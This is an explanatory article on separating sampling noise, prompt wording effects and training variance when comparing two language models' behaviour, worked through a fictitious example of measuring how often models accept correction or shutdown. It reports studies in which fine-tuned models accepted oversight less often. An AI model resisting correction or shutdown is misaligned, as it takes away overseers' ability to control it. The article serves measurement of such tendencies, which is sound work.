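# Separating sampling noise, prompt sensitivity and training variance when comparing the behavior of two language models

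## What a difference in behavior between two models consists of

A language model writes text one word fragment at a time, choosing each at random with probabilities set by its training, so it may answer the same request differently each time. Researchers and developers still describe models by how they tend to behave, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, which side it takes on a moral question, or whether it lets people correct or stop it. To measure these tendencies, they ask the model a set of questions, score each answer as a number and average the scores. The averages of two models nearly always differ. The statistical problem is to work out how much of that difference comes from the models themselves and how much from the particular answers, phrasings, questions and training runs used in the comparison.

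Such comparisons are now common, and Kaplan (2026) lists several in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues ran long conversations with ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful conduct had reversed although the model's name had not changed. Kaplan objects that none of these studies reports how small a change its method could have detected.

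### A gap of four points

Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether it accepts correction as readily as the old one. The developer writes 40 questions, each about a situation in which an operator stops the model, overrules it or plans to retrain it. Each question has 5 wordings meant to ask the same thing, and the developer collects 10 replies to each wording, which gives 40 × 5 × 10 = 2,000 replies per model. The old model accepts correction in 1,800 replies (90%) and the new one in 1,720 (86%). These figures are fictitious and serve as the worked example throughout.

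A recipe is the data, settings and procedure a developer uses to train a model. A run is one execution of the recipe, and it produces a fixed set of weights called a checkpoint. Each model comes from one run, so the developer has only one checkpoint from each of the two recipes they want to compare.

Kaplan found gaps about as large as the developer's in a real experiment on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Kaplan asked it 30 questions about accepting human oversight, each worded six ways. The unmodified model gave the accepting answer 91.4% of the time. The rate was 88.5% after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on correct medical advice and 85.8% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical advice. Kaplan treated the experiment's oversight results as only suggestive.

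### How a reply becomes a number

Acceptance of correction is one of many value-relevant measures, which record what a model does when a question calls for judgment about what is good or right. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" as an example of such a question and contrasts it with a question about the current immigration rate, which calls for a fact.

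A refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The unmodified Qwen model refused 87% of the 35 requests that Kaplan took from a standard collection. Researchers also give models questions from opinion polls and compare the answers with those of human respondents, or present a dilemma in which either option has a drawback and count how often the model picks a given option. Questions about oversight, like the developer's, are about whether the model would let its operator stop or change it.

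In all of these, a scorer, which may be a person, a rule or another AI model, turns text into a number. Bhatia and colleagues took five replies to each of 550 questions on 11 topics and had GPT-4o estimate the probabilities that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged those probabilities over replies and then over the questions in a topic. Two of them checked 100 of the classifications by hand and reported 92% agreement. Kaplan's scorer, also a language model, sorted the replies about oversight into acceptance, conditional acceptance and refusal. Only plain acceptance counted, so a reply like "I will stop, provided you let me finish this file" scored the same as a refusal.

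That last decision alone can create or remove a gap. Suppose the developer's old model gave 1,800 acceptances, 100 conditional acceptances and 100 refusals, and the new model gave 1,720, 180 and 100. If only plain acceptance counts, the gap is 4 percentage points. If conditional acceptance counts too, both models score 95% and the gap is zero. Neither rule is wrong, but they measure different things, and the developer can't choose between them by collecting more replies. Kaplan partly got around the problem by having a second AI model grade replies from 1 to 7, since a yes-or-no label can miss a partial change. The developer in the example keeps the strict rule, scoring plain acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0, so the average of a model's 2,000 scores is its acceptance rate.

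### Where the four points could come from

A prompt is the exact text that a model receives, here one question in one wording. Another 10 replies to the same prompt would have given a slightly different count, and this variation between replies of one checkpoint to one prompt is sampling noise. Kaplan had every model answer every prompt twice and compared the two samples. On a set of questions about self-interest, two samples from identical weights typically differed by about 3 points. Each of those samples held only 180 replies, so the developer's averages over 2,000 should vary less.

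A second possible source of the difference is the wording of the prompts. A model may accept a blunt order to stop but quibble with a polite one. Prompt sensitivity is this kind of variation in a checkpoint's average behavior, and it produces a gap between two models when the wordings suit one better than the other. The models' standing then depends on the prompt, according to *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab.

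The choice of the 40 questions also adds noise, even when the replies contain none, because the questions are a sample of all the situations the developer could have written about. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in the answers, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Each score would move by about 5 either way with a new set of 100 questions, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence of a real difference. Because the developer gave both models the same 40 questions, a question that is equally hard for both lowers both averages without changing the gap. Using the same questions does not remove interactions, in which a question shifts one model's score more than the other's.

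The effect of the training run is harder to see, because it can't be detected from the 4,000 replies. Training involves chance, for instance in the random numbers that set the order of the examples, so two runs of the same recipe produce checkpoints that behave somewhat differently. This difference is called training variance. If the developer had trained the old recipe again, the second checkpoint might have scored 88% or 91%, and one run per recipe isn't enough to tell.

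The scorer also makes mistakes. Kaplan's had trouble with replies that misread the question, for example by answering as though it were about the user's own situation, but labeled them anyway. If these errors are equally common for both models, they largely cancel in the difference. If the new model misreads questions more often, the extra errors look like a change in its attitude to correction. The wording of the scorer's instructions can also affect the labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that scoring the same replies twice with the same instructions cannot reveal how much noise the choice of instructions adds, and proposes scoring them under several phrasings instead. The scorer accounted for 2 to 16% of the noise in Kaplan's comparisons, but that figure comes from repeated scoring with fixed instructions, so it leaves out the effect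 of wording.

The remaining difference is a real effect of the new recipe, meaning that models trained that way accept correction less often, whichever questions, wordings and runs the developer uses. Such effects can be large. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two different datasets. One, made of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised the average probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38. The other, a synthetic set of instructions, raised it by only 0.01 and moved the model toward support instead. A gap of 0.04 is harder to distinguish from the other sources of difference.

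The observed gap is the sum of all these contributions, some of which may be negative. An observed drop of 4 points could be a true drop of 7 points offset by 3 points of luck in the new model's favor, or it could just as easily be no true drop and 4 points of bad luck.

### Variance, standard error and the law of total variance

Variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean. When scores are 0 or 1 with mean $p$, a share $p$ of them are 1s, which lie $1-p$ above the mean, and the rest are 0s, which lie $p$ below it. The variance is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 90% acceptance.

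A standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error over repetitions of the study. The average of $n$ independent scores, each with variance $v$, has a standard error of $\sqrt{v/n}$. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises researchers to report it beside every score. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If the developer's 2,000 replies per model were independent, the standard error of the gap between the models would be about 1 point, and the 4-point gap would look decisive.

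The replies are not independent, because fifty of them answer the same question and anything peculiar about that question affects all fifty. Miller handles this by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger pool that nobody sees in full. By the law of total variance, the variance of a single score then equals the variance of the question averages plus the average variance of the scores within a question.

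$$\text{Var(score)} = \text{Var(question averages)} + \text{average of Var(replies to one question)}$$

In a smaller example than the developer's, a model always accepts correction on half of the questions in a pool and accepts it in 60% of replies on the other half. Its overall rate is 80%, so the variance of one reply to one randomly chosen question is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The question averages are 1.0 and 0.6, each 0.2 away from 0.8, so the variance between questions is 0.04. The variance within a question is 0 for the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second, or 0.12 on average. The between-question and within-question variances add up to the total, 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

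Suppose an evaluator draws 10 questions from this pool and collects 20 replies to each. Averaging divides the question part of the variance by 10 and the reply part by 200, so the variance of the result is 0.04/10 + 0.12/200 = 0.0046, a standard error of 6.8 points. Treating the 200 replies as independent would wrongly give 2.8 points. Another 200 replies would lower the standard error only to 6.6 points if they were split evenly among the same 10 questions, but to 4.8 points if they were split evenly among 10 new ones.

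Wang calls the two parts data variance and prediction variance. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the same split to a measure of harmful answers, using 200 prompts and 8 replies per prompt from each of four models. Sampling more replies reduces the variance from replies but not the variance across prompts. The study therefore uses a paired comparison, comparing the models prompt by prompt, which removes the effect of prompt difficulty that the models share.

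Two parts are too few for the developer, whose results also depend on wordings, runs and the scorer. Each additional source of variation adds its own variance component, and the statistical model for the example must include them all. Variance does not cover every kind of error, however. A scorer that is too strict by the same amount every time adds nothing to the spread, so repeating the measurement will not reveal the error.

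### Where the method comes from

Analysis of variance is an old technique for splitting variation by source, by comparing group averages with the overall average and attributing the spread to whatever defines the groups. Psychologists and educational researchers applied it to test scores. The older approach, classical test theory, treated a score as a true value plus a single error term. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that this was too coarse because a person takes one of many possible test forms, on one of many possible occasions, from one of many possible testers, and each choice can shift the score. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser published a first article on separating these errors in 1963. The standard treatment is a book by Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues (1972), *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*.

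They named the approach generalizability theory. Its central idea is the universe score, a person's average over every observation that the person using the test would have accepted. An actual score is based on a sample of those observations, and its reliability depends on how well the sample represents all of them. For the developer, a checkpoint's universe score is its acceptance rate over all the questions about correction, in all the wordings, that would have served as well as the ones on the list.

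Shavelson and Webb describe a study that shows why splitting the variance is useful. Two interviewers each spoke with 20 disaster survivors, and two raters scored the interviews for anxiety. Differences between survivors, which the researchers wanted to measure, had a variance component of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer had one of 1.82, so how a survivor came across to a particular interviewer affected the scores almost as much as the survivor's condition. Differences in the raters' general strictness contributed 0.21. Better raters would therefore have improved the study far less than more interviewers would. Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* (1992) turns this reasoning into a routine of estimating the components in one study, then using them to decide how many essay topics and raters the next one needs.

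Stanford AIMS Lab applies the theory to language models by treating the model as the person, questions as test items and scorers as raters. The fit is good, and in one respect models are easier to study than people. A person cannot forget having answered a question, as Wang remarks, but a model can answer it afresh any number of times. Researchers can use these repeated replies to separate a model's consistent peculiarity on one question from chance variation between replies.

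The training run has no obvious equivalent in the theory's original setting, because nobody can bring up the same pupil twice. A training recipe is like a curriculum, and a model trained with it is like one pupil taught under that curriculum. The developer wants to compare two recipes but has tested only one model from each, though at great length.

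## Sampling noise: why one model answers the same prompt differently

The developer's 40 questions, each in 5 wordings, make 200 prompts, and each model answered every prompt ten times. A model's ten replies to the same prompt differ because a language model draws its words at random.

### How one prompt gives many replies

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token. That token joins the text, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this process decoding. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability of drawing token $v$:

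$$P_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{v'}/T)}$$

Here $z_v$ is the token's logit and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. At $T=1$ the probabilities are those the model learned in training. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly.

Suppose a model is told to stop, and at $T=1$ its reply begins with "Yes" 90% of the time and "But" the other 10%, so the odds are 9 to 1. Dividing the logits by the temperature $T$ raises those odds to the power $1/T$. At $T=0.5$ they become 81 to 1, so "Yes" begins 98.8% of replies. At $T=2$ they fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. At $T=0$ the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

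A reply may run to hundreds of tokens, and each sampled token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it. For example, a reply that opens with "But" will probably go on to raise an objection. One prompt therefore has an enormous number of possible replies, each with its own probability. The scorer gives each reply a 1 or a 0, and the model's acceptance rate on that prompt, $p$, is the total probability of the replies that score 1. There are too many replies to list, so the developer has to estimate $p$ from a sample.

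If the whole answer is a single token, such as "A" or "B", and the provider reveals the token probabilities, the evaluator can eliminate sampling noise by reading $p$ directly from them. Miller recommends this where possible. It doesn't work for written replies like the developer's, or for models that reason at length before they answer.

### The standard error of a yes-or-no rate

Replies to one prompt are independent, since the model starts afresh each time. The rule for averages of independent scores therefore applies, and with the variance $p(1-p)$ of a 0-or-1 score it gives the average of $n$ replies a standard error of

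$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the standard error takes four times as many replies. The effect of $p$ is easiest to see in numbers:

| True acceptance rate | Variance of one score | Standard error, 10 replies | Standard error, 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 15.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 0.09 | 9.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 3.1 points | 1.0 point |
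| 99.9% | 0.001 | 1.0 point | 0.3 points |

The standard error shrinks as the refusal rate approaches 0% or 100%, but it grows relative to the rate when refusals are rare, which is probably the case the developer cares about. With 100 replies, the standard error is about as large as a 1% refusal rate and about three times as large as a 0.1% rate.

The formula is also unreliable when $p$ is near 0 or 1, because in practice people substitute the observed share for the true $p$. If all ten replies to a prompt accept correction, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Yet a model that refused correction 26% of the time would still accept it ten times in a row about one time in 20. More generally, *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against error bars that rely on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent values follow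 a bell curve) when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points, and the developer has only 40 questions. The paper finds that such error bars usually understate the uncertainty by a wide margin on small tests.

The formula still gives an upper limit on the sampling noise in the developer's overall gap. Its standard error of about 1 point treats all the replies as independent, so it counts the spread between prompts as sampling noise. The actual sampling noise can only be smaller, so it is very unlikely to have produced a 4-point gap by itself.

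### What happens at temperature zero

Many evaluators set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise, but this also changes what they measure. Suppose a user corrects a model, and the model opens its reply with "No" 40% of the time, "Yes" 35% and "Sure" 25%. Suppose also that the opening word determines whether the reply accepts the correction. Sampled replies then accept it 60% of the time. At temperature zero, the model always opens with "No", so it appears never to accept the correction.

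Even without such a bias, greedy decoding hides how often a model would give each answer when sampled. If the new recipe lowered acceptance on a yes-or-no prompt from 95% to 55%, the greedy answer would stay the same, but a fall from 51% to 49% would flip it. Messing (2026) likewise notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the single output hides a distribution that may be very spread out.

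Miller calculates how setting the temperature to zero affects the error bar. Suppose a model's probability of scoring 1 on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance between question averages is 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. At temperature zero, every question average rounds to 0 or 1, so the variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, the sum of 1/12 and 1/6. The total is unchanged, but extra replies can no longer reduce any of it. If the probabilities are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, temperature zero also biases the result by moving the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Wang found this kind of shift between the two kinds of variance in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came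 from the choice of questions at 0.2 and from the replies at 0.8.

Temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same reply twice either. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware setups: two types of graphics processor (GPU), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of prompts processed together). The weights and prompts never changed. On AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points across the setups. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, it was about 1 point.

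The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digit of the sum. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two different orders gives two different results in the 16-bit format that most models use. This matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long reply contains many near ties. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The two replies differed from that word on. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared.

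Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* accepts the rounding explanation but disputes a common claim that the order of addition changes because parallel processors finish at unpredictable times. The lab says the same batch of requests always gives the same results, but the batch itself varies. A server groups requests from many users, and the size of the group depends on how busy the server is. That size determines how the machine splits up its sums, so a reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different replies from 1,000 greedy runs of a large open model, and 1,000 identical ones after rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that the fix slows matrix multiplication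 by about 20% and that results still differ between types of processor.

Different text doesn't always mean different behavior. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote six distinct versions of a program in 50 runs at temperature zero, and all six got the same score. On long tasks, scores can vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested models on fixing bugs in real software over many steps, running the same 500 tasks ten times for each combination of model, supporting software and temperature. At temperature zero, one combination solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks, depending on the run. Across all the combinations, the best and worst of ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and temperature zero never made the spread smaller. Some of this spread may come from the software environment in which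 the models worked rather than from decoding. Changing the temperature can also change the score substantially, as one model solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero.

Evaluators can no longer set the temperature on many current models. The services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 reject a temperature setting, according to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 does the same, according to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026). DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) confirmed this by showing that the same prompt, sent twice, produced two different derivations. Evaluators of these models have to use the provider's default temperature and sample repeatedly.

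### Comparing two models on the same questions

If the two models had answered separate sets of $n$ questions, the variance of the gap would be the sum of their variances. With the same questions, a term comes off:

$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two models' scores on a question, and their covariance is positive when the models tend to score high on the same questions. A paired comparison uses the difference in scores on each question, so a positive covariance reduces its variance. In Miller's example, two models have question averages spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, and pairing cuts the variance of the gap by a third. Pairing requires no extra data if the scores for each question are available.

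Pairing does nothing about sampling noise, however. On any given question the two models draw their replies independently, so their prediction variances simply add. Averaging over several replies reduces them and leaves the data variance, which comes from the choice of questions, where it was. Wang shows what each step achieves on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half:

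| Method | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis, one reply per question | 6 points | 12 points |
| Separate analysis, averaged replies | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one reply per question | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged replies | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

The 12 is a rounded figure, and the exact calculation gives about 11. Either step alone brings it down to 8, because the noise the other step would have removed remains. Both steps together let a developer detect a gap one-sixth to one-third as large.

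Averaging several replies per question helps most when, after pairing, the noise from the replies is larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Wang measured both across many pairs of models and several tests, using millions of scored answers, and found that the reply noise was usually larger. On MATH500, with about 1,000 replies per problem, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from the replies. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bugs that Bjarnason and colleagues used, Wang compared two versions of a model that started from the same checkpoint and went through different further training. The standard error from the questions was only about a sixth of that from the replies, so averaging 36 replies would shrink the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. In the experiment itself, averaging over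 five successive checkpoints raised the gap between the versions from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors, which made a doubtful result clear.

Wang's explanation is that current models have learned from similar data by similar methods, so models of similar overall ability do poorly on the same problems. In the data, with one reply per question, the variance of the paired difference is close to $p(1-p)$, the variance for one model alone, so the gap has roughly the same standard error as a single score.

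All of Wang's tests have right answers, though, and Wang says it is not yet known whether the findings hold elsewhere. They may not hold for tests of values. Two models can agree about which mathematics problems are hard but disagree about which operator orders deserve an objection, especially if the new recipe was meant to change how the model judges those orders. The covariance would then be smaller and the question part larger.

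### What more replies can and cannot reduce

In the developer's comparison, suppose the variance between question averages is 0.04 for each model, the two sets of averages have a correlation of 0.8, and wording makes no difference for now. Without pairing, the choice of questions alone would give the gap a standard error of 4.5 points. Pairing reduces this to 2.0 points.

Variation between replies adds to the standard error from the questions. With one reply per question, it would contribute 5.7 points, almost three times as much as the questions, in line with Wang's finding. With the developer's 50 replies per question, it contributes 0.8 points, and the combined standard error is 2.2 points. Ten times as many replies, or 18,000 more for each model, would reduce the combined standard error only to 2.0. The observed gap of 4 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the conventional threshold,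 and more replies to the same prompts, however many, would make little difference. Whether to add questions instead depends on the budget.

When these parts are estimated from real data, the question averages still contain sampling noise. The variance of averages over $K$ replies is the true between-question variance plus the within-question variance divided by $K$, so the questions look more different than they are. When Wang tested this on MATH500 with five replies per problem, the uncorrected estimate of the paired data variance was off by about 70%, and adding more questions didn't help. The correction is to subtract the estimated within-question variance, divided by $K$, from the variance of the averages.

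### Is it enough to repeat the evaluation?

A common alternative is to run the whole evaluation several times on each checkpoint and use the spread of the totals as the error bar. This takes almost no statistics and shows how far the score would move if someone repeated the test exactly. That is enough when only the questions on the test matter, as in Wang's example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The method also comes close to the right answer when sampling noise is much larger than all other sources of variation, as it was in the SWE-bench comparison.

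Five totals give a poor estimate even of sampling noise. Computing the variance among the replies to each question and then averaging over the questions works much better. In Wang's simulation of 100 questions with five replies each, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual questions.

The larger objection to repeating a test is that only the sampling varies between runs. Wang imagines a test of 100 questions, some of which have leaked into the training data of two models. By chance, 5% more leaked to model B. Each model always gets the leaked questions right and the others wrong. B wins by the same margin on every repeat, so the error bar is zero even though B is no better at anything. A fresh set of questions would reveal this, and so would a method that treats the questions as a sample.

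The training run is fixed in the same way, so repeated safety tests of one fine-tuned model give no information about how a second fine-tuning would have turned out. Wordings and scorers are fixed too. Messing writes out the variance of an average score term by term, and for a single scorer and temperature the part that concerns questions, wordings and replies is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question} \times \text{wording}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{reply}}}{NVR}$$

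for $N$ questions, each in the same $V$ styles of wording, with $R$ replies to each prompt. $R$ appears only in the last term. An evaluator who repeats the test a thousand times makes that term negligible and leaves the other three exactly as they were.

If an error bar leaves out the effect of prompt wording, collecting more questions makes the interval miss the true value more often. The interval gets narrower, but the error from using one particular wording stays the same size. Messing found, both in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better reply, that the usual 95% interval contained the right answer less often as more data was added.

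## Prompt sensitivity: when the wording of a question moves the answer

Collecting more replies to one wording of a question does not reduce the error from that wording, but using more wordings does. Adding prompts helps only if they are wordings of the same question. Researchers use "prompt variance" loosely for several kinds of change, some of which do not belong in an error bar.

### Questions, wordings and settings

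Suppose one of the developer's 40 questions describes an operator who stops the model halfway through copying a set of files. If the developer replaces the order to stop with a plan to retrain the model, the situation changes and the result is a different question. If the developer writes "halt" instead of "stop", only the wording changes. The developer could also leave the text alone and change the settings, which are the conditions under which the model answers. These include the system prompt (standing instructions that a company places before the user's message), the required answer format, and whether the model reasons at length before it replies.

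Other questions and wordings would have worked as well as the developer's, so the developer can treat the ones used as samples from a larger pool. But somebody chooses a setting such as temperature for a reason. Messing therefore treats questions and wordings as random draws but temperature as fixed, and compares it to a dose in a drug trial, where researchers testing two doses would report the effect of each.

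### When wordings count as random draws

Wordings are exchangeable if nobody could say in advance which will score higher, so swapping their labels wouldn't change the analysis. The developer's five wordings are then a random sample of the many possible ones. Their average is an estimate of the average over all possible wordings, and their spread indicates how far off that estimate may be. In practice, Messing requires all variants to keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

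A synonym usually meets this condition. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which eight models answered paraphrases of an 18-item questionnaire ten times each. The scores correlated at 0.99 with those from the original items and differed by 0.15 scale points on average. But the developer still has to check each synonym. Replacing "pause" with "shut down" creates a new question, because the model is then being asked to accept something more drastic.

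A friendlier tone is harder to judge. "Please stop now, and thank you for your work so far" is still an instruction, and it belongs in the pool if operators talk that way. "Would you mind stopping?" is closer to a request, so a model that declines has not resisted an order. If models predictably accept friendly wordings more often than curt ones, the developer should write both for every question and report the effect of tone. A hypothetical framing ("imagine that an operator...") has a similar problem, because the model may treat its answer as having no consequences.

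The developer's model replies in free text, but many tests of values offer a list of answers. Reordering the list can change the result, even though the question stays the same. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models on the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social axis, and the order of the options shifted the results of all seven models with more than a billion parameters. Two options have only two possible orders, so the evaluator can use both equally often instead of sampling them. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* when they asked models to choose between pairs of countries. For one analysis, they kept only the choices that stayed the same in both orders, about 80% of the trials.

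Reversing a question can also change how a model's judgment appears. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether it was wise to use a tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Most models answered "Yes" less often than they should have, and nearly all of those tested with five rephrasings remained too cautious. The researchers then asked whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "No" meant going ahead. In four of 16 models, the apparent caution was mostly a preference for the word "No". An evaluator who asks only one form of the question cannot separate that preference from the model's judgment, but averaging the two forms cancels it.

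A changed persona fails the condition, because a model told to answer as a retired judge is describing how a retired judge would answer. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave personality questionnaires to 13 small open models under five personas, using five versions of each persona's description, the task instruction, the questionnaire item and the answer symbols. They counted differences between personas as the effect of interest and differences between versions as artifacts. For many questionnaire items, the artifacts explained more of the variation than the personas did.

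However, much of that effect came from changes other than rewording the questions. In most of the models, the task instruction and the answer symbols (1 to 5 or A to E, for example) moved the answers more than paraphrases of the item or the persona did. Schwager and colleagues treat different symbols as equivalent versions, but under Messing's condition the symbols are part of the answer format, so changing them changes a setting. The measured size of prompt sensitivity therefore depends on which changes a researcher includes.

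Switching off reasoning also fails the condition. Messing warns that it can affect how software parses the answer and even what the test measures. A model may consider why the operator wants it to stop if it reasons first, but simply comply if it answers at once.

No test can settle in every case whether a change in wording is harmless. For questions with a right answer, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as harmless if the right answer stays the same and the prompt still contains the information needed to find it. An AI judge checked 2,400 altered questions and found five that broke this rule. The developer can't use the same check, because a question about accepting correction has no answer key, but could ask several readers whether someone who agreed to stop under one wording would be inconsistent to refuse under another.

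### Why settings need separate results

Suppose the new model accepts correction in 95% of replies with reasoning on and 77% with reasoning off. The average, 86%, describes neither setting. If the developer treated the two settings as random draws, the 18-point difference would give the average a standard error of 9 points, which is too large to detect a 4-point gap between the models. The developer would also be counting a large and probably repeatable effect of reasoning as noise. A company that plans to run the model with reasoning on needs the 95% figure.

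One faulty prompt can greatly inflate the measured effect of wording. Messing tested models on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with four versions of the prompt. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the prompt terms made up 2.7% of the variance of the average score. A fifth version omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. Messing excluded this version because it broke the rule about answer format.

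Trhlik and colleagues compared how context, paraphrasing and temperature affect models' preferences. The models chose which of two countries was better on some trait, such as having "better vibes", either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For one Llama model, preferences shifted significantly in 22 of 60 comparisons between contexts (37%), 3 of 30 between paraphrases (10%) and 8 of 150 between temperatures (5%). A test at the 5% level gives false alarms about 5% of the time when there is no real difference, so the temperature result is about what chance would produce.

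Relative to its own average, each of the five models leaned toward the richer countries of the Global North when given only the bare question, and toward the Global South when writing a video script. Random draws would not move all five models the same way. The bare question is therefore itself a context, and the researchers recommend reporting the context alongside any claim about what a model prefers.

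### What a paired comparison cancels

Once the developer has a pool of true wordings, it matters how each one affects the two models. Write model $A$'s average score under wording $w$ as its overall level $\mu_A$, plus the effect $\beta_w$ that the wording has on both models, plus an extra effect $\gamma_{Aw}$ that it has on $A$ in particular. Doing the same for model $B$ and subtracting gives

$$Y_{Aw} - Y_{Bw} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\gamma_{Aw} - \gamma_{Bw})$$

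The shared effect $\beta_w$ drops out, and only the interaction remains. If a curt wording lowers acceptance by 6 points in both of the developer's models, the scores fall from 90% and 86% to 84% and 80%, and the gap stays at 4 points. The effect cancels only if both models get the same wordings. If the developer had tested the old model last year with a polite prompt and the new one this year with a curt prompt, the measured gap would include the 6-point wording effect.

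The interaction can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Romanou and colleagues tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They used the original prompts and then the same prompts with five quotation marks added at the beginning and end. The average accuracies were:

| | Original prompts | Quotation marks added | Average |
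|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.5% | 62.0% | 70.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 75.7% | 68.5% | 72.1% |
| Gap | +2.8 points | −6.5 points | −1.9 points |

The quotation marks lowered the two models' scores by 11.8 points on average, and this shared drop does not affect the gap between them. But the larger model lost 9.3 points more than the smaller one, enough to turn a 2.8-point lead into a 6.5-point deficit. An evaluator who used only one column would have ranked the models confidently, but the other column gives the opposite ranking. The average gap of −1.9 points has a standard error of about 4.7 points, calculated from the difference between the two columns, so these four scores are not enough to tell which model is better on prompts in general.

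Few users put their questions in quotation marks, but paraphrasing can also affect models unequally. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.1 points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 4.8 points. This widened the gap between them from 4.7 to 9.4 points.

### Brittlebench: how much of a model's variance comes from the prompt

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in standard benchmarks in four ways. They introduced errors such as typos and split words, padded prompts with extra characters, added material such as a persona or an emotional appeal, and paraphrased the text. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each model, they used the law of total variance to split the variance of its right and wrong answers into variance between questions and variance between versions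 of the same question.

Differences between prompt versions accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models and more than about a quarter in the two commercial ones. Larger open models did no better on this measure than small ones. The most damaging word-level error lowered each model's average accuracy by 6 to 10 points, while the most damaging paraphrase lowered it by at most 1.2 points in every model except GPT-5, which lost 5.7.

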